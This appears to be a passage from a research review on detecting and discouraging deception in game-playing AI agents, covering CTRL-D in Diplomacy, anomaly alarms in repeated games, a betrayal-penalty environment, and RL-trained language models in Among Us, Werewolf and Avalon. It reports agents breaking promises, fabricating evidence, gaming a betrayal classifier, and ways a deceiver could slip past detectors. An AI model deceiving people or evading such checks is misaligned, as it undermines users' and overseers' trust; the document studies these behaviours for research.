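*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for false proposals called CTRL-D, short for counterfactual reinforcement learning against deception. It estimates what each side would gain or lose if the recipient of a message went along with it. The estimates come from the value function of Cicero, Meta's human-level Diplomacy agent, which also broke promises, as *AI Deception* documents. The researchers want to warn players about suspicious offers before they commit their orders.

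### Lies labelled by the players who told them

The lies for training and testing CTRL-D came from a dataset that Peskov, Cheng and colleagues published in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). They ran twelve games between people, from novices to top-ranked players. A chat bot carried all messages and held each one back until its sender had marked it as truthful or a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. The players' instructions defined lying as saying what one knows to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener, and a message that mixed truth with lies counted as a lie. Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5%.

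These labels record what the sender intended when writing the message. Most studies of deception in games have to infer intent afterwards from the dialogue or the player's actions.

In the two games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for testing, recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies, and about three quarters of the messages they suspected were true. They judged 88.3% of all messages correctly, but most messages were true. (The paper at one point gives 88.3% as the share of lies that people spot, apparently by mistake.) Specific lies were easier to catch. Half of the lies that both the recipient and the best computer model caught contained the word "support", which rarely appeared in the other lies.

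### From a message to three differences

CTRL-D starts by translating a message into game orders. A parser turns the message into a graph of who does what to whom, and a program converts the graph into orders. For example, if Austria tells Italy that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks for support there, the resulting orders are for Austria's unit in Serbia to hold and for Italy's unit to support it. The same research group had trained a system of this kind on hand-annotated messages for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's play.

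A proposal from player j to player i therefore combines the order â_i that j wants i to give with the order â_j that j promises to give. CTRL-D also needs an alternative to each order. The recipient's alternative, a_i, comes from Cicero's policy and is an estimate of i's best plan. The proposer's alternative, a_j, is another order that j could give instead of â_j.

Cicero's value function then estimates the future reward of each player under different combinations of these orders. With u_i for the recipient's value and u_j for the proposer's, and leaving out the board and the other five players, CTRL-D calculates three counterfactual value differences:

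Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Bait is what the recipient appears to gain by accepting if the proposer keeps the promise. Switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the proposer breaks the promise. Edge is what the proposer gains from the recipient believing a promise that the proposer breaks.

The last step is a classifier. The language model BERT converts the message's text into a list of numbers, and CTRL-D appends the three differences. A small neural network takes this list as input and outputs the probability that the message is a lie. The network was trained on 344 messages that experts had translated into orders by hand and 1,500 more that went through the parser. The 344 messages contained 59 lies but only 28 proposals, so they provided few examples of how the differences relate to lying.

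### An offer from Germany

Suppose Germany asks France to move its army from Burgundy to Belgium, and promises that the German army in the Ruhr will support the move. The Ruhr also borders Burgundy, so the German army could instead move into Burgundy as the French army leaves. If the French army stays, that attack fails. The values below are invented, and a dash marks a value that CTRL-D does not use.

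| France | Germany | Value for France | Value for Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in Burgundy | Supports as promised | 0.30 | – |
| Moves to Belgium | Supports as promised | 0.42 | – |
| Moves to Belgium | Attacks Burgundy | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Stays in Burgundy | Attacks Burgundy | – | 0.20 |

Bait is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, Switch is 0.42 − 0.15 = 0.27, and Edge is 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13. Bait minus Switch is −0.15, so if France accepts and is then betrayed, it ends up 0.15 below the value of its own plan.

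Bait and Switch also determine how much trust the offer requires. Let q be the probability that Germany keeps its promise, and assume that staying in Burgundy is worth 0.30 to France whatever Germany does. Moving is then the better choice if

0.42q + 0.15(1 − q) > 0.30

which means q must be above 0.56. In general, q has to exceed 1 − Bait/Switch.

For the Austrian request to Italy, Wongkamjan and colleagues report a Bait of about 0.054, a Switch of 0.102 and an Edge of 0.011. Italy's alternative was to attack Vienna, and Austria's was to attack Trieste. On the same assumption as before, Italy should help only if it thinks Austria is at least 47% likely to hold as promised. Austria gains very little if Italy believes it, yet Wongkamjan and colleagues present the request as a deceptive proposal.

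The values replaced by dashes in Germany's column are needed to tell whether Germany gains by breaking its word. If Germany's value is 0.40 when both sides carry out the deal, attacking Burgundy would lower it by 0.07, and Germany would have no reason to break its word. If the value is 0.25 instead, attacking would raise it by 0.08. Edge is 0.13 in both cases, because it assumes that Germany attacks and measures only how much France's trust helps. The temptation to break the promise would be a fourth difference, u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(â_i, â_j). Cicero's value function could supply it, and it is odd that CTRL-D leaves it out.

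### Nineteen lies out of eighty

The main test used 1,000 messages from the dataset, of which 80 were lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1, comparing the message with Cicero's predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
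| Peskov and colleagues' neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Human recipients | 0.252 | 0.203 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |

CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, giving a precision of 0.950. With so few flagged messages, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The human figures match the 207 lies in Peskov and colleagues' own test games rather than these 80 lies, so the comparison with humans is only approximate.

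When asked directly, Llama flagged 455 of the 1,000 messages as lies, but 412 of those were true, which made it useless as a warning system. It tended to treat any mismatch between a message and Cicero's predicted orders as a sign of lying, although a player usually has many reasonable orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues go too far in concluding that current approaches based on language models do not appear capable of recognising deception. They tested a small model, with 8 billion parameters, and only prompted it, whereas CTRL-D had trained on labelled lies. The result is very weak evidence about the much stronger models available in 2026.

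A second test used 40,000 online games with 13 million messages from people and from Cicero. The data had no labels for lies, so human reviewers read the flagged messages with the earlier conversation and the final orders, and judged whether the sender had deceived the recipient. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727. The Llama version that compared orders flagged 6.6% with a precision of 0.282, and the version that answered directly flagged 41.3%, which was too many to review.

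The paper doesn't report how many messages the reviewers checked, so the uncertainty around the precision of 0.727 is unknown. The reviewers saw only flagged messages, so they could not measure recall. CTRL-D's correct flags made up about 1% of all messages (1.4% × 0.727). If about 5% of all messages were lies, as in the labelled games, it would have caught roughly one lie in five, close to the recall of 0.238 in the first test.

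### Whether the values are doing the work

The classifier uses both the text and the value differences, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report a version that uses the text alone. This is the study's most serious gap, because without that comparison we can't tell how much of the precision comes from Cicero's value estimates.

The value estimates were poor at detecting false proposals without the message text. In preliminary experiments, a rule that flagged a message when all three differences passed a threshold had a precision of 0.140 and a recall of 0.429. A weighted sum of the differences had a precision of 0.250 and a recall of 0.214. Giving the three differences to Llama made it flag even more true messages, and its precision fell to 0.081.

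Changing how the classifier reads text, however, made a large difference. When RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type, replaced BERT and everything else stayed the same, including the value differences, recall rose from 0.238 to 0.413 and precision fell to 0.767. The classifier caught 33 lies instead of 19 but raised nine more false alarms.

A detector that doesn't use value estimates scored only slightly higher than an earlier model and human players, which is some indirect evidence that the estimates would help. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) combines BERT with counts of features such as hedging words and pronouns, and with game information such as the season and the players' scores. It treats only the marked lies as certain, and all other messages as a mixture that may include more lies. It reached a macro F1 of 0.60 on the Diplomacy dataset. F1 combines precision and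 recall into one number, and macro F1 averages the F1 for lies with the F1 for true messages. Peskov and colleagues' best model had reached 0.57 in 2020, and human recipients 0.58.

CTRL-D's counts in the 1,000-message test give a macro F1 of about 0.67. The value estimates may account for some of CTRL-D's advantage, but the two studies used different test messages. CTRL-D's test also contained only 80 lies, so catching a few more or fewer would change the score noticeably. Running CTRL-D's classifier without the three differences would be a better test of the value estimates' contribution than any comparison between papers.

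### Lies with no proposal in them

CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of those 61, the parser had found no proposal, so there were no orders to evaluate. Many lies in Diplomacy don't propose moves. One player, for example, lied by writing "I can settle for survival. Deal." Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies in the dataset by keyword, and only 286 mentioned moves. Others were false excuses, professions of loyalty or claims not to have decided yet, and more than half fitted none of the categories.

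The parser had made mistakes in the other 20. When the researchers corrected its output by hand, CTRL-D caught five of these lies, raising recall to 0.300. It still missed the remaining 15, so a better parser alone would not fix most of these misses. In a test restricted to messages that explicitly proposed moves, recall was 0.413 and precision 0.868.

The one false alarm is more informative than the misses. In a message to Russia, Germany recommended a move into Galicia and promised not to interfere if Russia kept using its Baltic fleet to defend Sweden against England. Germany kept its promise, although it could have made a short-term gain by breaking it.

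CTRL-D has the same limitation here as the component rewards had with Red's true and false alibis. If two German players sent this message on the same board, one sincerely and one not, CTRL-D would have to give both messages the same probability of being a lie. The differences show that Germany had a motive and an opportunity to deceive, but not what Germany intended. The classifier can learn only how often people in similar positions, using similar words, were lying.

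A motive to lie is also weak evidence of lying when so many players have one. *PieArena* (2026), a study of negotiations between language models, gives a rough idea of how much lying helps. In 3,270 runs, the side that lied more tended to take a larger share of the deal, but only by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation in the gap between the two sides' lie rates. This is a correlation, so some of it may reflect other differences between the models or their positions.

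Comparing promises with later orders does not reveal intention either. A player can sincerely promise support, then hear from a third player that an attack is coming and use the unit elsewhere. The reviewers in CTRL-D's second test would probably have counted that as deception, since they judged messages largely by whether the final orders matched. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which had language models play the full game, has the same problem. The researchers used a judging model to identify promises made by the model playing France, then compared them with its later moves. Over eight games per model, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises and Kimi K2 the largest. These figures measure reliability, which matters to an ally, but they count both promises that were lies from the start and promises that the model abandoned later.

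### Using the differences as a penalty

Subtracting Switch or Edge from a Diplomacy agent's reward whenever it sends a proposal would penalize honest proposals as well as false ones. In the Burgundy example, Germany would receive the same penalty whether it supported France or attacked it, because the differences depend on what Germany could do. The agent could avoid the penalty only by not making offers that require trust, including many that make alliances possible.

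The penalty would have to depend on what the agent was planning. Human players' plans are hard to observe, but a designer can have an agent choose its orders before it writes a message and log them. The penalty would then apply only when the promised order differed from the planned one, and Edge could help determine its size. An agent could still learn to plan to keep its promise while writing the message, then choose new orders after sending it. Penalising every broken promise would prevent this, but it would also punish agents that changed their plans for good reasons.

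If the designer used a detector like CTRL-D instead of a log, the penalty would have to be larger to make up for the many lies the detector misses, as with undetected bluffs in poker. If being believed gains Germany 0.13 and the detector catches 23.8% of lies, the penalty has to be above 0.55. This calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught, but an agent could avoid most penalties by moving its lies out of explicit proposals and into vague assurances, which the parser cannot turn into orders.

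The penalty would need a value function that stays fixed or that the designer trains separately, because otherwise the agent's training could change the estimates used to judge it. But a fixed value function becomes outdated as the other players adapt to the penalty, the way the caller did in the one-bet poker game.

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained their classifier on human lies and did not retrain Cicero or any other agent to be more honest. They have not yet tested whether CTRL-D's warnings help people during live games. They warn that work on detecting deception could make future systems better at hiding it. An agent trained against the detector would have a direct incentive to learn to hide its deception.

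## Repeated games: detecting deception from unexpected payoffs

CTRL-D judges one Diplomacy proposal at a time, by what each side stands to gain from it. Players who meet repeatedly can also use what they have earned so far as evidence. If a player has earned much less than it would have with an honest partner, its beliefs about the partner are probably wrong, even if it cannot tell what the partner is doing.

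In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) use this idea to build an alarm for victims that cannot reason as deeply as their opponents. The alarm, marked by the Hebrew letter aleph, is an addition to the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), a standard framework for agents that plan around other agents.

### A sender that pretends to be random

In this framework, an agent of depth −1 has no model of its opponent, and an agent of any higher depth k assumes that its opponent has depth k − 1. A depth-0 agent cannot represent a depth-1 opponent, because that opponent's reasoning contains a model of the depth-0 agent.

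Alon and colleagues simulate a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver has depth 0 and knows of two kinds of depth −1 sender. A random sender picks each offer at random. A threshold sender gains 1 − a − ψ from an accepted offer a, where the threshold ψ is 0.1 or 0.5. It starts with offers near zero and raises them only after a rejection. The receiver should reject a threshold sender's low offers until they stop rising. Rejections do not affect a random sender's offers, so the receiver should accept any offer from that sender.

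A depth-1 sender can simulate this receiver and exploit it. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The receiver gets about 0.1 a round, compared with 0.5 from a sender that really is random. A deceptive sender with a threshold of 0.1 keeps 40% more than the receiver expects, and one with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 70% more.

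Alon and colleagues say the disguise holds because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. That can't be the whole explanation, since a threshold sender is even more likely to make low offers, which should gradually undo the disguise. Yet in their simulations the receiver kept believing the sender was random. One possible reason is that a threshold sender, as they define it, never raises its offer after an acceptance, so a single small rise at that point would rule it out.

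They count a policy as deceptive if it benefits the deceiver, makes a false belief seem more likely than the truth, leads the victim to a worse choice, and comes from an agent that reasons more deeply than the victim. The last condition makes the definition narrow. For example, Red's alibi in Among Us would not qualify unless Red reasoned more deeply than the crew.

### Checking the offers and the payoffs

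The alarm tests each known type of sender separately. The receiver simulates 200 games with a sender of that type and compares them with the real game.

The typicality check looks at the sequence of offers. It compresses the real sequence and the simulated ones with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a sender that offers 0.1 every round is too regular to pass as random. The real sequence passes if its compression ratio c lies between two percentiles of the simulated ratios:

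q_δ ≤ c ≤ q_(1−δ)

The reward check does the same with the receiver's total reward so far:

q_ω ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≤ q_(1−ω)

For example, a receiver that accepts every offer from a random sender collects 6 units over 12 rounds on average. With ω at 0.1, the accepted range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, or roughly 4.6 to 7.4 units. With ω at 0.3, it narrows to about 5.4 to 6.6 units. A sender that offers 0.1 every round gives only 1.2 units in total, which is below both ranges.

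For each type θ, the receiver keeps a mark f(θ), which starts at 1 and changes each round by

f_t(θ) = f_(t−1)(θ) and typicality passed and reward passed

A type that fails either check once is permanently ruled out, because the model assumes that senders never change type. The alarm goes off when no types remain. Larger values of δ and ω narrow the accepted ranges, which makes the alarm more sensitive. (The paper says at one point that a small ω narrows the range, but its algorithm and results show the opposite.) The reward check usually triggered the alarm first, but the typicality check was more likely to do so when the reward range was wide.

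### A threat that needs no explanation

Once the alarm goes off, the receiver stops using its beliefs about the sender, since none of them fit the observed payoffs, and rejects every further offer. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Some Diplomacy agents also punish partners, but for breaking a specific promise, whereas this receiver can punish the sender without knowing what it did wrong.

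Rejecting everything leaves both players with nothing, so it helps the receiver only if the prospect of rejection changes the sender's behaviour beforehand. This can happen because a depth-1 sender simulates the receiver, including its alarm, and can predict which offers would trigger it.

To estimate roughly how strong the threat is, suppose ω is 0.1 and a sender with a threshold of 0.1 offers 0.4 on average. Over the 12 rounds, the receiver collects 4.8 units, just inside the accepted range, and the sender gains 12 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.1) = 6. Offering 0.1 would gain the sender 0.8 a round, so it would need eight such rounds to do better. If it opened with 0.5 and then dropped to 0.1, the reward check would rule out the random type by the third round.

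A sender with a threshold of 0.5 has less to lose, because offers of 0.4 gain it only 1.2 over the whole game. With ω at 0.3, it would have to offer about 0.45, which cuts the gain to around 0.6. This fits the simulations, in which the high-threshold sender complied only when δ and ω were low.

The threat also has to be credible. After the alarm, a receiver that maximized its own payoff would accept 0.1 rather than get nothing, and a sender that foresaw this would ignore the threat. The threat works in the simulations because the program fixes the receiver's response in advance and the sender knows the program. A sender that did not know about the alarm would be punished without being deterred. The threat has no force in the last round, because there are no future offers to reject.

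### What the receiver gained and lost

With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. That made the outcome more equal, but the receiver did not always end up with more money:

| Sender | Receiver's reward per round, no alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, threshold 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.2 at a good setting |
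| Deceptive, threshold 0.5 | About 0.1 | Above 0.1 only when δ and ω are both 0.1 |
| Genuinely random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at low settings, less at high ones |

Against the high-threshold sender, the receiver did worse under most settings than if it had let itself be fooled, although the sender also lost heavily.

Although the random sender was not deceptive, false alarms reduced the receiver's reward from playing with it by at least a fifth. On these figures, the alarm raises the receiver's reward by about 0.1 a round against a low-threshold deceiver and lowers it by about 0.1 against a random sender. It would increase the receiver's reward overall only if at least around half of the senders that looked random were deceivers, unless it also kept some deceivers from playing.

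Alon and colleagues report that the chance of a false alarm against a random sender stayed below 50% when δ and ω were both 0.1, and came close to 100% when both were high. They call the mechanism overly aggressive. Much of this false-alarm rate follows from the design. A random sender has about a 20% chance of failing the reward check in the last round alone when ω is 0.1, and about a 60% chance when ω is 0.3. The receiver runs both checks every round and never reinstates a type, so the chances of a mistake add up.

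A deceiver can also stay inside the accepted range. The low-threshold sender kept posing as random and varied its offers enough to pass both checks for as long as it benefited from doing so. The alarm therefore did not make it honest, and even led it to disguise itself better. But the better disguise required the sender to give up more reward, because it could pass the reward check only by giving the receiver roughly what a random sender would. This limits the harm from undetected deception.

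The alarm detects opponents that the receiver has no model of, and these need not be deceptive. A wrong assumption about how random senders behave could also set it off, as could an unusually generous partner, because the reward range has an upper limit. That limit would be easy to remove, but the alarm would then miss a deceiver that is generous early on in order to cheat later. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no marks with a measure of how well each type fits.

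Making the victim reason more deeply is not an obvious alternative, because *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) reports evidence that excessive modelling of others leads to paranoid-like behaviour.

All of these results come from simulated agents that plan using models the researchers gave them. The receiver knows every simple type of sender in advance and is wrong only about how deeply the sender reasons. An agent trained by trial and error in a larger game would have to learn how normal partners behave, and its alarm would be only as reliable as that knowledge.

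### When a deceiver meets a deeper reasoner

The other test is a zero-sum game, which Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the paper. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, which then applies for 12 rounds. One player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player never does. These are the row player's winnings, which the column player loses:

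| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player of depth −1 expects its opponent to choose columns at random, so it prefers the top row in table 1, where that row is worth 2 on average and the bottom row 2/3, and the bottom row in table 2. A depth-0 column player can therefore infer the table from the row chosen, and it keeps its loss at zero by choosing middle in table 1 and left in table 2.

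A depth-1 row player exploits this by starting with the bottom row in table 1. The column player infers table 2, chooses left and loses 4. (The paper's text names the opposite columns, but its payoffs imply the ones given here.) The average gap between the two players was 7 points, out of a possible 8. A depth-2 column player recognizes the bluff and chooses right, winning 2 points whenever the row player bluffs with the bottom row. The depth-1 row player mistakes this for random noise and keeps losing.

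Alon and colleagues then gave the alarm to the row player. Neither player learns its payoffs until the end, so the reward check had nothing to work with. The typicality check used the frequency of each action instead of gzip, and passed a type if

|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency

for each action. In this version a larger δ makes the alarm less sensitive.

When the column player's choices stopped looking like those of a depth-0 player, the alarm went off and the row player, which had been bluffing, switched to the row with the higher minimum payoff. In table 1 that is the top row, where its payoff is never below 0. A truthful row player would also choose the top row, so the alarm protected the row player by making it stop bluffing. The column player responded with the middle column, and both scored 0.

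### Alice, Bob and the hidden food

An earlier, smaller project tried to detect betrayal with a trained classifier and penalise it. *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) describes a game in which each agent searches for food in its own small grid but can see only the other agents' grids, so it depends on messages from the others about where its food is.

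Each round, the game scatters the remaining food at random across all the grids. An agent that eats gets a reward. If an agent sends its partner to an empty square, the partner's food goes uneaten and may turn up in the agent's own grid next round. But an agent that fails to eat grows hungrier, and hunger adds noise to its messages, so starving a partner makes the partner's directions less reliable.

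An agent, Alice, trained by reinforcement learning for 100,000 steps on grids of five squares. Her partner, Bob, followed a fixed truth-telling rule. Pittaras counted a message as betrayal if the square it pointed to most strongly, before any hunger noise, held no food. Betrayal rose as Alice trained, and she came to earn more per step than Bob. The measure also counts honest mistakes, but those should have become rarer as she learned.

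Bob could not adapt, just like the frozen caller in the one-bet poker game. He never learned to distrust Alice or to mislead her in return, so the experiment does not show that her betrayal would last against an opponent who could learn.

To detect betrayal, Pittaras ran the trained Alice for 500 episodes and recorded 33 features at each of 4,982 steps, including hunger, rewards and messages sent. A small neural network trained on these features reached a macro F1 of 68.35%, compared with 49.36% for a baseline that guessed from probabilities. The features carry some information about betrayal, but the network still made many errors. It learned from Alice's games, so the score does not show how well it would work with another agent.

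The project trained agents with a penalty for betrayal but published no figures for the results. The June 2022 slides *Learning and Penalizing Betrayal* scheduled those experiments for August. By October, Pittaras was subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward, based on the classifier's estimated probability of betrayal. He had proposed building the penalty into the learning loss instead, but had not done so. The agents learned to bring the classifier's betrayal scores close to zero, which he interprets as gaming the classifier, not as honesty. He planned to add recent play history to the classifier's features and remove features that agents could exploit.

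The game's log records where the food was, so a penalty could have used the true betrayal labels instead of the classifier's guesses. Comparing the two penalties would have separated the effect of penalising betrayal from the effect of using a weak classifier.

A check on Bob's rewards would have been harder for Alice to game, because she could pass it only by letting him eat about as often as an honest partner would. It would still have to allow for hunger, because a starving partner can send Bob to an empty square while trying to tell the truth.

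## Among Us and other talking games: language models with several rewards

Alice's messages to Bob could only point to a square, so checking them against the food was easy. A language model playing Among Us can say anything, which makes its messages harder to check and to reward. Winning or losing gives little guidance about what to say, because a Crewmate can argue well in a meeting and still lose the game. Researchers have therefore rewarded the talk separately and split those rewards into parts, so an observer can examine what each part encourages and whether any part encourages telling the truth.

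### Listening and speaking

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified Among Us with four Crewmates and one Impostor on a small grid of rooms. After someone reports a body, each living player speaks twice, in at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) a turn, and then everyone votes. Between messages, the program asks each living Crewmate whom it would vote for. The answers do not affect the game. Each answer is the set of probabilities that the language model gives to the names, so the answers track what the Crewmates believe during the discussion.

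The listening part trains each Crewmate to name the true Impostor q from everything it has seen and heard, written τ:

L_listen = −log π(q|τ)

This loss falls as the Crewmate puts more probability on the right player, from 1.39 at a probability of 0.25 to 0.11 at 0.9.

The speaking part is a reward. Let B be the sum, over all living Crewmates, of the probability that each gives to the true Impostor. A Crewmate that has just spoken receives

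r_speak = B_after − B_before

Impostors train with the sign of the reward reversed, so they earn more when the crew becomes less sure that they are Impostors. With a single Impostor, this reward is close to the belief-manipulation bonus in Rescue the General, except that it uses the change in a probability instead of in its logarithm.

Both parts are added to the rewards for winning and for finishing tasks. Another term keeps the model's language close to the original. When Sarkar and colleagues set that term too low, the agents produced random tokens after a few rounds of training.

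The untrained RWKV model with 1.5 billion parameters won less than 20% of its games as the crew, and so did the version with 7 billion. Training on the game's reward alone helped considerably, but the agents ended up voting for every player with about equal probability, even when they started from a model that could already identify Impostors. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate sharply, and agents trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained on the game's reward alone. The speaking reward accounted for relatively little of this improvement, because agents that had learned to listen were already sharing their suspicions.

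Each of these comparisons is based on three training runs against an Impostor that did not adapt. Sarkar and colleagues then trained crews and Impostors against each other's earlier versions, and the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run.

One failure during development shows how easily a reward for talk can go wrong. When all the Crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to say nothing. Only the Impostor spoke, and everyone voted to eject the speaker. The crew won almost every game, although an Impostor could have beaten this strategy by staying silent too. A blank message would probably have earned a speaking reward, since it marked its sender as a Crewmate. The researchers stopped this by freezing one Crewmate's policy, so that the others could not rely on a private code.

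### A lie that points to the right player

We can apply the speaking reward to the round in which Red killed Blue. Suppose Green, Pink and White start the meeting with beliefs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 that Red is guilty, so B is 1.0. The later values are invented.

| Message | True? | B afterwards | Speaker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink: "I saw Red outside Electrical." | Yes | 1.7 | +0.7 |
| Pink: "I saw Red kill Blue." | No | 2.3 | +1.3 |
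| White: "Green was standing by the body." | Yes | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Pink earns the most by lying, and White loses reward for a true remark that makes others suspect Green, who had only found the body. Like the belief-manipulation bonus, the speaking reward distinguishes informing from misleading only about who the Impostor is. It does not account for other false beliefs, such as that Pink witnessed a killing.

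Sarkar and colleagues report that the trained Crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever was most convincing. In one sample game, a Crewmate accused the Impostor of killing Player Blue, although the body was Player Purple's and Blue was taking part in the same meeting. The Crewmate had identified the right player despite the false evidence, and the crew ejected the Impostor.

The listening loss does not correct this. It teaches a listener how often a certain kind of accusation is right, not whether the speaker saw anything. If Crewmates who invent evidence usually suspect the right player, believing them is the accurate response. Inventing evidence may also help the Impostors, who learned to copy how Crewmates accuse people. Crewmates who reported only what they saw would have been harder to imitate. Crewmates who had not seen the killing also tended to support other players' claims.

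Since the game records what every player observed, a designer could add a component that compares each message with its speaker's observations. Sarkar and colleagues did not do this, but they consider the made-up evidence potentially dangerous outside the game and name truthfulness as a goal for later work.

### Five terms, one of them for leaks

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, split the reward further. They began with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, in six games. The results were unstable. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training and ended around 0.38. For full games they then switched to

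R = λ₁·Read + λ₂·Influence + λ₃·Events − λ₄·Format − λ₅·Leak

where each λ is a weight that the designer chooses.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Read | How well the agent's private guesses about hidden roles match the real ones |
| Influence | Whether other players' later votes and approvals move the way the agent intended |
| Events | Useful steps such as exiling an opponent or protecting a teammate |
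| Format | Answers that the game program cannot interpret |
| Leak | Illegal public disclosure of hidden information |

Zhang and colleagues leave winning out of this reward and log it separately to test whether better reading and influence lead to better play.

Their example of a leak is a player revealing private team knowledge during a public phase, so the penalty applies to a true statement. If another player asks a Werewolf about its partner, a truthful answer incurs the leak penalty. Silence and a false answer do not, because neither discloses anything, and the false answer may also earn an influence reward. The leak penalty therefore favours concealment for any player with something to hide, and it gives no reason to prefer silence to a lie.

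The term is probably meant to prevent accidental confessions, which early versions of Xu and colleagues' Werewolf agents sometimes made and which end the game quickly. But the paper doesn't define exactly which disclosures count as illegal. If the penalty also applied to a Seer who announces what it found out at night, which Werewolf normally allows, it would discourage the villagers from sharing their best evidence. The paper also gives no value for the weight and no results with the penalty removed, so the size of the penalty's effect is unknown.

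The influence term encourages deception more directly. For Werewolves, it measures how much villagers turn their suspicion on each other or avoid voting for a Werewolf. A separate experiment used only this kind of reward to train an agent to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins when the Werewolf wins. The agent chose an innocent player and earned a reward when the others voted for that player. The rate at which votes hit the chosen player rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B and 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and the Werewolf side's win rate rose by 48.0% and 16.5%, respectively. Three other models improved by smaller amounts.

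A similar experiment in Avalon has a better way of measuring influence. The other players first vote on a proposed team without hearing the agent, then hear its message and vote again. The difference between the two votes is counterfactual, like the one CTRL-D calculated for Diplomacy proposals, but it comes from real choices instead of a value function. All five models that Zhang and colleagues trained improved at getting the result they were aiming for, by 10.6% to 21.3%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure doesn't distinguish a good argument from a false one, and warn that rewarding influence alone could produce agents that are effective at moving a group in the wrong direction.

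### What the separate logs showed

Zhang and colleagues recorded every term separately so that they could see why an agent improved. These are their approximate values at the start and end of training:

| Game | Win rate | Reading | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, 6 players | 0.25 to nearly 1 | 0.05 to 0.70 | 0.10 to over 0.60 |
| Werewolf, 9 players | 0.10 to 0.95 or more | Rose, then fluctuated | Rose to 0.70 |
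| Avalon | Near 0 to 0.65–0.75 | Rose to 0.85–0.90 | Rose to nearly 1 |

In nine-player Werewolf, the agents kept winning more and gaining influence over others after their role inference had stopped improving steadily. The total reward alone would not have shown this. Late in training, the agents may have gained more from swaying votes than from working out who deserved them. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that role inference may have become noisier or more selective. In Avalon, the agents' influence was almost perfect, but they still lost a quarter to a third of their games, so influence over votes was clearly not enough to guarantee a win.

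An experiment without training shows more plainly why the two abilities need separating. The researchers prompted models on the villagers' side of Werewolf to write down their beliefs about roles, to plan their influence on others, or to do both. With Qwen3-4B, the villagers won 21% of games with neither prompt, 30% with the belief prompt, 12% with the influence prompt and 34% with both. A player that persuades others before working out who is guilty can get innocent players exiled. The harm was specific to Qwen3-4B, though, as villagers using Qwen2.5-7B won 33% of games with the influence prompt alone, compared with 24% without it.

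The published curves leave out the leak and format penalties, and none of the logged terms counts false statements, so the logs cannot show whether the agents became more secretive or less truthful as they improved. The opponents were also fixed, like the frozen caller in the one-bet poker game. The trained villagers played 100 games against each of nine models playing the Werewolves, and won between 72% (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B). This shows some generality, but those models could not learn from their losses either.

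Some of the evidence looks unfinished, since the paper describes one training curve as a placeholder for a run still in progress. The paper also reports that blinded human raters scored the trained agents' games 2.52 out of 5 and the untrained model's games 1.43. But one of its checks excludes the agents' games against the model Qwen3.7-Plus because of overlap with the evaluator, which suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

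### When a component stops teaching

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several rewards to train a detector instead of a player. Their version of Avalon drops special roles such as Merlin and calls the Resistance Good and the Spies Evil. Language models wrote nearly all of the dialogue, following instructions to use 37 tactics that range from sharing evidence to misleading with true statements and outright lying. The detector, based on Qwen3-8B, takes the place of a Good player. After each round, it writes a hypothesis about each of the other four players, rates how suspicious they are, describes what they believe, and predicts which of them are Evil.

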